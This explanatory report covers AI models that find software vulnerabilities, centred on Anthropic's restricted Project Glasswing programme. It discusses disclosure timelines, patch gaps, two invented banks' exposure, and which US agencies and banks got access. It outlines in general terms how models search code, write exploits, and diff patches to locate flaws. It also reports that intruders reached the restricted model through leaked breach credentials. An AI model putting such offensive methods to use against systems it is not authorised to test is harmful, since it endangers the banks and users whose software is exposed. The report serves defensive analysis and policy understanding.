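# Government and bank access to AI tools that find software vulnerabilities, and the gaps between allied countries

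## How AI finds software flaws, and what access to it gives a defender

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use to break in or cause harm. Finding a serious one in well-tested software used to be slow work for a small number of specialists. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can now do much of that work overnight. The same ability would help a thief or a hostile state, so since April 2026 AI developers have first offered the models best at finding flaws through restricted-access programmes, which admit only organisations they have vetted. The best known is Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, whose launch partners include Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase.

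Most of the early members were American. Governments, central banks and commercial banks in allied countries have sought the same access, with very different results. The access gap is the difference in whether and when countries or institutions can use such a model. How much the gap harms a bank that has to wait depends on how flaws are found and how fixes reach the machines that need them.

### One flaw, from report to installed patch

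OpenSSL is a free software library that many programs use to encrypt traffic and check digital signatures. On 27 April 2026, Thai Duong of the security firm Calif, working with Anthropic and its AI model Claude, reported a vulnerability in OpenSSL to its maintainers. When OpenSSL checked a signed message of a certain unusual form, it could release memory that the program calling it still needed. This could cause a crash, corrupt memory or, at worst, let an attacker run their own code on the machine, according to *CVE-2026-45447* (2026), the entry on the flaw from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

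The flaw was a zero-day until the finders came across it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, so there is no patch, which is a change to the software that removes a vulnerability. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability. Flaws can remain in programs for years without anyone writing an exploit for them. This one may have been old, since the affected versions of OpenSSL go back to a line first released in 2015.

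Calif reported the flaw privately to the maintainers. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, gives the maker time to repair a flaw before it is published. Igor Ustinov wrote the fix, and the flaw became public on 9 June, 43 days after the report. Red Hat's version of Linux runs on many corporate servers, and the company's bug record, *CVE-2026-45447 openssl* (2026), lists an update for its products two days later. A bank with such servers remained vulnerable until it had tested the update, installed it and restarted whatever depended on it.

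Users of OpenSSL's newer versions could get the patch by upgrading, but the fixed releases of two older lines went only to customers with a premium support contract. This restriction matters more to banks than to most organizations because banks keep old systems for a long time.

Those who find a flaw customarily keep it secret for at most 90 days. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for zero-days, sets publication of the details for day 90, even if the maker released a patch earlier or hasn't released one at all. The limit falls to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Other finders are more lenient, such as OpenAI, which usually publishes only once the maker consents. Any time limit is a compromise between pressing the maker to release a patch and protecting users who don't yet have one to install.

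AI has led some organisations that find flaws to give software makers less time to fix them before publication. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's window, for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, to 30 days for the two most serious grades and 45 days for the rest. The window is shorter because a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to turn up in another model's search, so nobody can rely on it staying secret for three months. Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) announced a more gradual cut for Project Zero, to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, after software makers objected that a sudden cut would make flaws public before they could fix them.

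The OpenSSL case suggests how tight 30 days is. A repair that took 43 days would miss the new deadline and only just fit within the 14-day extension that Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows for a maintainer who is making progress. Anthropic has not always held to even the 90-day limit. In November 2026 it was still tracking serious flaws that were past that deadline and unpublished, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

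### How a model searches a program

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the simple method that Anthropic's researchers used with the model behind Project Glasswing. They put the program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection. The model first ranks every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain a flaw. A file that only defines some constants gets a 1, and a file that handles logins or takes in raw data from the internet gets a 5. The researchers then run many copies of the model in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the highest-ranked, and essentially ask each copy to find a vulnerability.

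Each copy of the model reads the code and identifies a possible flaw, such as a very long input overrunning the space set aside for it. It then runs the program to test for that flaw, adding diagnostic code where that helps, and repeats this as needed. It finishes by either stating that the file has no flaw or writing a report with steps to reproduce the problem and a proof of concept, which demonstrates that the flaw is real. A fresh copy of the model then reads the report and judges whether the flaw is genuine and important enough to pass on.

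This method depends on running the program. A language model can easily write a convincing account of a flaw that does not exist, but a crash is strong evidence of a real one. For errors in the handling of memory, the main kind that Carlini and colleagues looked for, a standard checking tool separates real flaws from imagined ones almost perfectly. A bank's own programs may have other kinds of flaws, such as a missing check on who can approve a transfer, which are harder to confirm by running the program. Success rates from open-source code (code that anyone may read and reuse) may therefore overstate how well a model would do inside a bank.

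Still, in open-source code, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 in total and yielded several dozen other findings. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers had long tested by "fuzzing", which means feeding a program millions of random inputs and waiting for a crash. Fuzzing had missed the flaw because triggering it took a very unusual input, which is unlikely to come up at random but which someone reading the code might think to try.

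The model can also propose a patch by rewriting the faulty lines. The obvious check is to rerun the input that caused the crash, then the program's ordinary tests. Anthropic's policy is to send a candidate patch with the report where it can, label the patch's origin, and leave the final version to the maintainer. A patch that stops one crash may break something else or leave a related flaw open, and the maintainer would have to deal with those problems.

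AI models are finding flaws faster than maintainers can patch them. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of its work on open-source software. By 2 November 2026 its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had examined 6,376 and confirmed 94 per cent of them as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, more than half of them without that outside check, and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. The tally probably misses some patches that were not announced, and maintainers have had little time to act on recent reports. Even so, Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), states that some maintainers had already asked the company to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

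As of December 2026, the strongest models can find flaws in heavily tested software, write working exploits for many of them, and carry a simulated attack on a company network from first entry to full control without human help. In one such simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, models from the end of 2025 completed about a third of the steps on average. Project Zero, whose researchers were already among the best in the world, now finds several vulnerabilities a week in targets where it once found a few a year, according to Silvanovich.

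### What the same skill gives an attacker

Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview specifically to break into software. Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general progress in coding and reasoning, which made it better at both repairing and exploiting flaws. A proof of concept shows a maintainer that a report is worth reading, but an attacker can also build on it to write an exploit. In one test, Carlini and colleagues had models try to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker had already patched. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier public model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

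The attacker also has less to do after finding a flaw. One that works is enough, whereas a defender has to write a report, design a patch and keep a payment system running in the meantime.

Patches help attackers. Anyone can compare the old version of a program with the new one, and the changed lines show roughly where the flaw was, so an attacker has much less to search than the original finder did. Attackers have always been able to do this, but the work took long enough to protect users for a while. Carlini and colleagues estimate that it takes a skilled researcher days to weeks per flaw. Their model did the same work without human help, starting from public records of the flaw and its fix. Silvanovich now treats the time from patch to exploit as zero, as a rough model of how attackers behave. Users are exposed to anyone with a capable model during the "patch gap", the time between the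 release of a fix and the moment they install it.

Attackers may sometimes find a flaw without seeing the patch for it. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before the patch was public, from only a rough idea of what the flaw concerned. Even a vague warning shared between governments or banks may therefore be enough for an attacker to find the flaw.

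Banks find it hard to patch quickly because they test updates before installing them. A faulty update can stop payments just as an attack can, and in July 2024 one from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted businesses across the world. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), from the EU board that monitors risks to the whole financial system, warns that the time for patching is shrinking from weeks to hours.

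How much of this danger has arrived is less certain. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported figures from the security firm VulnCheck showing that attackers had used only about 1% of the flaws that AI had found. But the count can only include flaws known to have been found by AI, and attackers who find flaws this way have every reason to keep quiet about it. By the end of September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to come out ahead in the long run, because developers will catch flaws before releasing their software. Access matters most in the months before that happens.

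### Model access, findings and patches

Arguments about "access" often confuse three things that a developer or a government can share. Model access is use of the AI model itself, findings are the vulnerabilities someone has discovered with it, and patches are the repaired software. A bank may get any one of these without the others, and each helps against different flaws.

Most of the protection against flaws in widely used software comes from the patch. When the OpenSSL maintainers released their patch, a bank in Madrid could install it as soon as a bank in New York could, and neither needed to have used the model that helped find the flaw. If American companies use a restricted model to fix flaws in the operating systems, browsers and libraries that everyone runs, users in other countries get much of the benefit without needing anyone's permission, though they get it late and only for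 supported versions.

A bank that knows where a flaw is can protect itself before a patch is available. It can switch off the affected function, block the kind of message that triggers the flaw, or watch for signs that someone has already exploited it. But the finding has to be kept secret, and every additional recipient could leak it. Members of Project Glasswing at first worked under confidentiality agreements. Tech Brew reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had loosened these so that members could share what they found. Financial regulators had been pressing for this in private because most of them were outside the programme, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

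Patches and findings from elsewhere don't help with code that only one bank has. A large bank runs programs that its own staff or contractors wrote, some of them decades ago, to move money, calculate interest or connect one old system to another. Outside researchers don't read that code, and Anthropic's own searches cover open-source software and closed software whose owner has given permission. A bank's private code therefore gets examined only if the bank, or someone it trusts, has access to a model and runs it on that code.

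Access also lets an organisation that finds a flaw in its own code start repairing it the same day, because it doesn't have to persuade a maintainer or observe a disclosure window. In a rough comparison from Anthropic's May update, business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while volunteers and other maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws reported to them. The two groups of flaws are not alike, and the first probably includes many minor ones, but Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code.

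That comparison also shows that a bank outside the programmes still had ways to find flaws. Carlini and colleagues advised defenders in April to start with the models already on sale, which would find many flaws even if they missed the subtlest. Access to models also varies in degree. Developers use training, filters and monitoring to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, but these safeguards can hinder legitimate security work. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded a programme that gives vetted professionals its strongest models with fewer safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

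### Two banks, eight weeks apart

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Bank A and Bank B have equally good security teams, but Bank A gets access to a restricted model on day 0 and Bank B gets it on day 56. On day 0, each bank has one flaw in shared software and one in its own code. A bank counts as exposed to a flaw from day 0 until it installs the repair.

A researcher elsewhere reports the shared flaw on day 0, and the software's maker releases a patch on day 40. Each bank takes 10 days to test and install the patch, so both have fixed the shared flaw by day 50. Each bank also needs 10 days with the model to find the flaw in its own code and 20 more to repair it. Bank A finishes that repair on day 30 and Bank B on day 86.

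| Days exposed (invented numbers) | Bank A | Bank B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in shared software | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Flaw in the bank's own code | 30 | 86 | 56 |
| Sum | 80 | 136 | 56 |

The delay adds eight weeks to the exposure of Bank B's own code but does not change exposure to the shared flaw. Sharing findings would shorten the exposure in the first row. If the researcher tells Bank A about the shared flaw on day 5 and the bank switches off the affected function on day 7, its exposure to that flaw drops from 50 days to 7. Bank B could do the same after one confidential message, without using the model.

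The harm from an unrepaired flaw also depends on when attackers get a comparable model. Suppose they get it on day 35 and could not have found either flaw before. Both banks are then open to attack through the shared flaw for 15 days, until day 50. Bank A has already repaired its own code, but Bank B's is open to attack for 51 days. If attackers get the model on day 90 instead, both banks have finished their repairs by then and the access gap has done Bank B no harm. Earlier access helps only if attackers get a comparable model before the slower defender finishes, and nobody knows in advance when that will be.

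The calculation assumes that Bank B does nothing about its own code until day 56. If a public model can find the flaw, and Bank B starts on day 0 and works at the same speed, it also finishes on day 30 and there is no gap. Access to the restricted model matters for flaws that public models miss.

### The bodies involved

AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train the models and, unless a government steps in, choose who may use them. Intelligence agencies, such as the US National Security Agency, spy on foreign systems and protect their own government's, so an unpatched flaw can be useful to them as well as dangerous. Civilian cyber agencies, such as Spain's INCIBE, warn companies and the public about vulnerabilities and help them respond to attacks. AI testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, measure what new models can do, sometimes before release. Central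 banks issue money and usually run the systems that settle payments between commercial banks. Bank supervisors check whether banks are sound and can require them to act. The European Central Bank is both a central bank and the supervisor of the euro area's largest banks.

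## Project Glasswing: how one company chose who got access

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but decided not to put it on general sale. The company said that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that no developer had yet built safeguards strong enough to stop customers from using such a model for attacks. It also expected competitors to catch up soon, so it planned Project Glasswing to give the makers of important software the model first and let them fix the flaws it found before then. Anthropic was discussing the model with US officials, but it chose the project's members itself.

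### The terms at launch

Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners: Apple; Microsoft; JPMorganChase; the cloud and chip companies Google, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Broadcom; the network equipment maker Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. All eleven have their headquarters in the United States, and JPMorganChase was the only bank. Anthropic also gave access to just over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, which it did not name, bringing the total to about 50.

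Members could run the model on their own code and on open-source software. Anthropic expected them to search source code for vulnerabilities, test finished programs without looking at the source, and run penetration tests (simulated attacks on a system with its owner's consent). Members were to share what they learned with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

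Money did not keep organisations out, although the model was expensive. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) fed into the model and $125 per million it produced. The thousand-run search of OpenBSD cost under $20,000, so the credits would have covered about 5,000 searches of that size. A large European bank could have paid for a few of them from its ordinary security budget if Anthropic had given it access.

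### A rule that counts the people affected

In April Anthropic described Project Glasswing's members only as organisations behind critical software. On 2 June it announced about 150 more. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any new member's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

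Few banks come near that figure. If a bank with 10 million customers runs payment software written by its own staff, an attack that shuts it down harms those customers and everyone waiting to be paid by them, but that is far fewer than 100 million people. The company that makes the database underneath that software may supply thousands of banks, so it easily meets the threshold. No country in the European Union has 100 million inhabitants, so even an attack that affected everyone in Germany would fall short. A European organisation qualifies only if it matters across borders, as a euro-wide payment system does, or if it makes software that much of the world runs. Most of the largest companies that make such software are American.

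There is still a good case for the rule. Every new member takes effort to vet and gives outsiders another way to reach the model, so it makes sense to start where one repair protects the most people. But need also depends on whether an organisation can find its security flaws without the model. The big software makers already employed many of the world's best security researchers, while a smaller organisation may have had no other way to find them. The rule also gives very little weight to code that only one bank runs.

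Outsiders could not check how Anthropic applied the rule. The 100 million was the company's own estimate, and it covered only "most" new members, so some got in below it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new members. The company did say that they came from more than 15 countries, that many were software vendors, and that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware were now better represented. Readers can tell little about the balance between countries from that count, because the group could have included as few as 15 organisations outside the United States.

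SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that two bodies serving allied governments, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had gained access. ENISA advises governments and companies but doesn't maintain any bank's software, so its access did not lead to a search of any euro-area bank's own code.

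Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had lobbied Anthropic for two months to get in, and argued that AI companies now help to decide which defenders get the best tools. The White House objected to widening the programme, and Anthropic worked with existing members, maintainers and the US government for several weeks before settling the June expansion. The New York Times reported in May that Anthropic had refused a request for access that a member of a Chinese think tank made at a conference in Singapore. At the launch in April, Anthropic had suggested that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might eventually be better placed to run such work, but in December 2026 the company was still running admissions itself.

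### Uninvited users on the first day

One reason for a short list is to keep the model away from attackers, but a few people got into Mythos Preview without authorization on the day Anthropic announced it, Bloomberg News reported two weeks later. They belonged to a private channel on Discord, a chat service, and had reportedly used details from a recent data breach at Mercor, a company that supplies contractors to AI developers.

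Using a model through somebody else's access is less serious than stealing the model, because the developer can cut the intruder off. Still, the episode shows why security shouldn't be judged by the number of organisations on the list. The developer and every member have employees, contractors, passwords and cloud accounts, and an intruder needs only one way in. This is an argument for few members, since 200 organisations have more weak points than 50. Banks left out for the sake of safety went without the model even though the access controls were flawed from the first day.

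How well members guard their access probably matters more than how many there are. Anthropic required the June entrants to meet its security standards before using the model, and has since published detailed standards. For the highest level of access, it asks organisations to use sign-in methods that resist phishing, run background checks, restrict what their computers can send out, and replace, at least every seven days, the digital keys that give programs access (*Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). A capable bank in any country can meet these conditions.

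### What the first members found

On 22 May Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Most had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered Mythos Preview's rate of false alarms better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. The model also helped one member bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal had broken into a customer's email account.

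Mozilla's figure of 271 is more solid than the 10,000 because Mozilla fixed those flaws and offered the update to every Firefox user, whether or not they were part of Glasswing. The 10,000 is the number of flaws found. Anthropic could not publish the details without endangering users, and it gave no total for the flaws members had fixed.

Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the results suggest how far the members' count may be overstated. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6 per cent as real, but only 62.4 per cent as high or critical. If the members' 10,000 findings were equally unfiltered, a check would confirm about 6,200 as high or critical. The share would be higher if the members had already removed weaker findings, but either way they found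 thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks.

Critics doubted that the model was as exceptional as Anthropic claimed. One independent security researcher examined the company's test of Firefox exploits, in which Mythos Preview had far outperformed Claude Opus 4.6. The test used an imitation of Firefox with some protections removed, and the older model had already found the flaws. Nearly every success relied on the same two flaws. Mythos Preview gained full control in 72.4 per cent of attempts, but in fewer than 5 per cent when those two were excluded. This is a fair objection to the more dramatic claims about exploits, but it does not apply to the 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in the real browser.

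Outside testers tried eight open-source models on one of the flaws highlighted at the April launch, and all eight identified it. One was a small model that cost 11 cents per million tokens, against at least $25 for Mythos Preview. If cheap models that anyone can download find the same flaws, a bank outside Glasswing has lost little by waiting, though attackers can download them too. But the testers already knew which flaw to look for, which Anthropic's researchers had not known. The result also doesn't show how many false alarms the models would raise across millions of lines of sound code, and false alarms use up a security team's time.

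Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. This result and Mozilla's are good evidence that the model's abilities were more than marketing. Early members had a real advantage in the spring of 2026, but probably a smaller one than the launch announcement implied, because public models could already find many of the easier flaws.

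### More flaws than people to fix them

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws it has found in open-source software. The ledger at first shows only a coded fingerprint of each flaw, and Anthropic reveals the details later. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck compared the ledger with Anthropic's September total of 26,153 findings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). About 10 per cent of the findings had reached the ledger, and 202 of the 26,153, or 0.8 per cent, had a fix. Two months later the total had grown by nearly 12,000 and the recorded fixes by 15, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

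These percentages depend heavily on Garrity's choice of denominator. Anthropic counts every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability the model produced as a "candidate", even before anyone has checked it. Nobody has yet reviewed most candidates, and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported. Among the flaws reported to maintainers, the share with a patch is far higher, though still low.

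| Count (2026) | Fixed | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May | 75 | 530 serious flaws reported to maintainers | 14% |
| Garrity, September | 202 | 26,153 candidates, mostly unchecked | 0.8% |
| VulnCheck, November | 217 | 37,966 candidates, mostly unchecked | 0.6% |
| Anthropic, November | 629 | 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers | 12% |

The two November rows also show different numbers of fixes. VulnCheck counted the entries that the ledger marked as fixed, while Anthropic counted every patch it knew of that had followed one of its reports. Even on Anthropic's figures, 4,458 reported flaws had no known patch. Banks inside and outside Glasswing may be running the affected software, and membership alone does not fix these flaws.

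Neither count covers the members' own products. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, pointed out that flaws Microsoft or Cisco find in their own software and patch quietly never appear in the ledger. Garrity's figures therefore cover the part of the work that relies most on volunteers, and don't show how the members dealt with their 10,000. Anthropic's figures have weaknesses too. The 94 per cent of checked findings that it calls real include duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix. In November the company had to lower its total of reported flaws because many duplicated its own earlier findings.

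The delay comes mostly from a shortage of people. Before Anthropic reports a flaw in the usual way, someone has to reproduce it, reassess how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write to the maintainer. In May another 827 confirmed serious flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them, and those that reached a maintainer took two weeks to patch on average. In October Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) still described human checking of findings as the bottleneck. The original budget looks lopsided in hindsight, with $100 million in credits for running the model and $4 million in cash for organisations that support open-source security. Anthropic added a $35 million fund in August, partly for patching, but this also consists of credits, which can pay for a model to draft a patch but not for the time of the volunteer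 who has to decide whether to accept it.

For shared software, there was little point in admitting more organisations until somebody had cleared the backlog, because every new searcher sends reports to the same overstretched maintainers. But a bank that searches its own code adds nothing to their load, so the shortage of volunteers was never a good reason to keep out a bank that could do its own repairs. Anthropic's own systems show how much an owner can repair. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported that the company had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in them by the end of November. That is nearly 30 times the number of open-source patches, though many of the issues may have been trivial.

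### From a list of members to an application form

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and offered Glasswing members Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable 5's filters detect a risky cybersecurity request, they send it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the filters cautiously, and Dianne Penn, one of its product managers, told Axios that they would also divert some legitimate security work. People outside Glasswing could now use the new model for most purposes, but not for all the security work that members did with it. A US export order interrupted access to both models in June. The arrangement has otherwise continued with Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November, each with a public Fable counterpart.

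A more important change for banks came on 21 August, when Anthropic began to share the model's findings more widely than the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from a user whose instructions can steer the model towards an attack, and that someone who receives only a suggested patch has much less opportunity to do harm. Companies on Claude's Enterprise plan could therefore use a product called Claude Security to have Mythos 5 scan code they owned. They received a list of flaws with severity ratings and proposed repairs, and a person had to approve each repair.

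A bank outside Glasswing could use a restricted model to search its private programs for flaws if it had the Enterprise plan and was willing to let an outside service read its code. This option became available 136 days after the first members got access, a far longer delay than the eight weeks in the example of Bank A and Bank B. How much the delay harmed a bank depends on what it did in the meantime with public models, which Claude Security had offered since the spring.

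Two further programmes followed on 8 October, when Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced the risk of attacks enough. The Critical Infrastructure Defense Program provides models, engineers and threat research to companies that already protect power grids, water systems and transport, and these companies find and fix flaws for their customers. The eleven founding partners include Accenture, Deloitte, Hitachi and the industrial security firm Dragos. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that Anthropic had also offered its models and technical support to more than half of the US states. Sabin (2026) noted in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that Anthropic had not said who would pay for the computing, and that it was unclear how the partners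 would test repairs without disrupting a utility's operations.

The other programme, OSS Scanner, gives open-source projects free scans and sends them the results without human review. Some maintainers had asked for this because they preferred quick, unfiltered reports to waiting for a reviewer. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) limits the service to established projects that matter to infrastructure or users' security, and recommends it only to those that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Maintainers have to check the results themselves, which can take considerable work. By VulnCheck's count, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. That leaves at most 44 per cent that did, far below the earlier figure of 94 per cent, though one project is a small sample.

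### Who can apply in December 2026

Security teams now apply through the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic expanded on 6 October. Its three tiers all include the Mythos models but differ in how many safeguards Anthropic relaxes.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
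| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

The rules contain no list of eligible countries. A bank in Frankfurt or Tokyo fills in the same form as one in New York, and it can also hire an approved security firm to do the work and deliver a finished report. But nationality can matter indirectly. In October Anthropic said it considers the applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone will divert the model's abilities to another use or force the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are sensible, but broad enough to justify refusing almost anyone.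 A refused applicant can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic judges the new application too.

Most of the barriers that existed in April are gone for ordinary defensive work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost. The restricted models' lead has also narrowed. In a test that asked models to rediscover known vulnerabilities, Claude Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, scored 81.3 per cent with its safeguards off, compared with 78.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 89.6 per cent for Mythos 5.2. A vetted user of Opus 5.5 in December can therefore do roughly what members of a closed programme could do in September.

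Specialized Access, the top tier, is still hard to get. Anthropic and the US government review every application in depth, and operating critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify. Most banks will not need this tier, but an allied central bank might if it wanted its own testers to attack the system that settles payments between commercial banks. It would then have to apply through a review that involves a foreign government. Organisations that Anthropic picked for Glasswing in April or June move into the tier without new approval for the current models. Allied institutions that apply now have no date by which to expect an answer.

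## The United States: which agencies and banks got access

By late April 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) and at least five of the largest American banks had access to Claude Mythos Preview. American organisations had a better chance of getting access than foreign ones, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps banks, power companies and other critical infrastructure defend themselves, did not have it.

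### The NSA had the model and CISA did not

Axios reported that Anthropic had briefed CISA on Mythos's abilities but had not given the agency access to the model. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests new models for the government, was reportedly already trying it out.

Security teams at banks and utilities have often relied on CISA for warnings and for advice on what to fix first, so its exclusion affected more than its own networks. The NSA could use the model for spying as well as defence, and Axios' *Scoop* on the NSA could not establish how the agency was using it. Most other users were searching their own networks for flaws. If the NSA was doing the same, banks benefited only if it reported the flaws it found in software they also used.

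Neither CISA nor Anthropic explained the delay. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and President Trump had proposed cutting as much as $707 million from its budget. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, told Congress that resources were "more limited than I would like". Axios found no clear evidence that CISA's weakened state made it slow to ask for access, though it may have. Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, was among the officials negotiating access for civilian agencies, and the Treasury was also negotiating.

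### A supplier the Pentagon had blacklisted

These officials were negotiating with Anthropic while the government was also fighting it in court. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon thought these exclusions too vague, and in February it designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", meaning a supplier whose products could endanger national security. The label typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

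The Pentagon barred Anthropic from its contracts and ordered companies that work with the military to remove Claude from that work. Trump told the whole government to stop using Anthropic's technology. A judge blocked the blacklisting in March, and in April the company could do business with every department except the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. When some civilian agencies asked whether they could use Mythos, the White House budget office said it was looking into the matter.

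The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's newest model while the Pentagon's lawyers argued in court that the company's tools threatened national security. According to Axios' *Scoop* on the White House's plans, the Pentagon could keep using Anthropic's models during the lawsuit, but its existing Claude service ran on older terms and lacked the latest updates.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Defence officials said they feared that Anthropic would not be available when the military needed it. That worry is serious for a model that helps run an operation, but less so for one that searches for flaws, because the NSA would keep its findings even if Anthropic withdrew the model. The designation did not distinguish between these uses. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement, gave a simpler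 explanation: the Pentagon's failed negotiation had in effect become policy for the whole administration, and other agencies wanted exceptions.

The courts have since reached opposite conclusions about the label, because the Pentagon had relied on two different rules. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had reasonable grounds to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Anthropic said it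 was considering a further appeal.

### Bank chiefs at the Treasury

The largest banks got access much more easily. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), held a meeting at the Treasury to which they had summoned the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs at short notice. JPMorganChase's chief could not attend, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Regulators class all of these banks as systemically important, meaning trouble at one could spread through the financial system. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that officials were worried about the whole system and were not just continuing the quarrel with Anthropic.

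Bessent and Powell urged the banks to take the model seriously and run it against their own systems, but did not describe any specific threat. JPMorganChase was already a launch partner in Project Glasswing, and within a week Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were testing the model too, according to Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). Wells Fargo is not among the named users, although that list may be incomplete.

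Officials encouraged the banks, but Anthropic gave them access. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, described a larger role for the government, saying that Anthropic had agreed to hold back a public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own decision. Both accounts may be partly right, since the company was talking to officials before the launch. The five banks known to have had the model in April all belonged to the small group that Bessent and Powell had invited.

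### Urgent repairs at large banks, second-hand warnings for small ones

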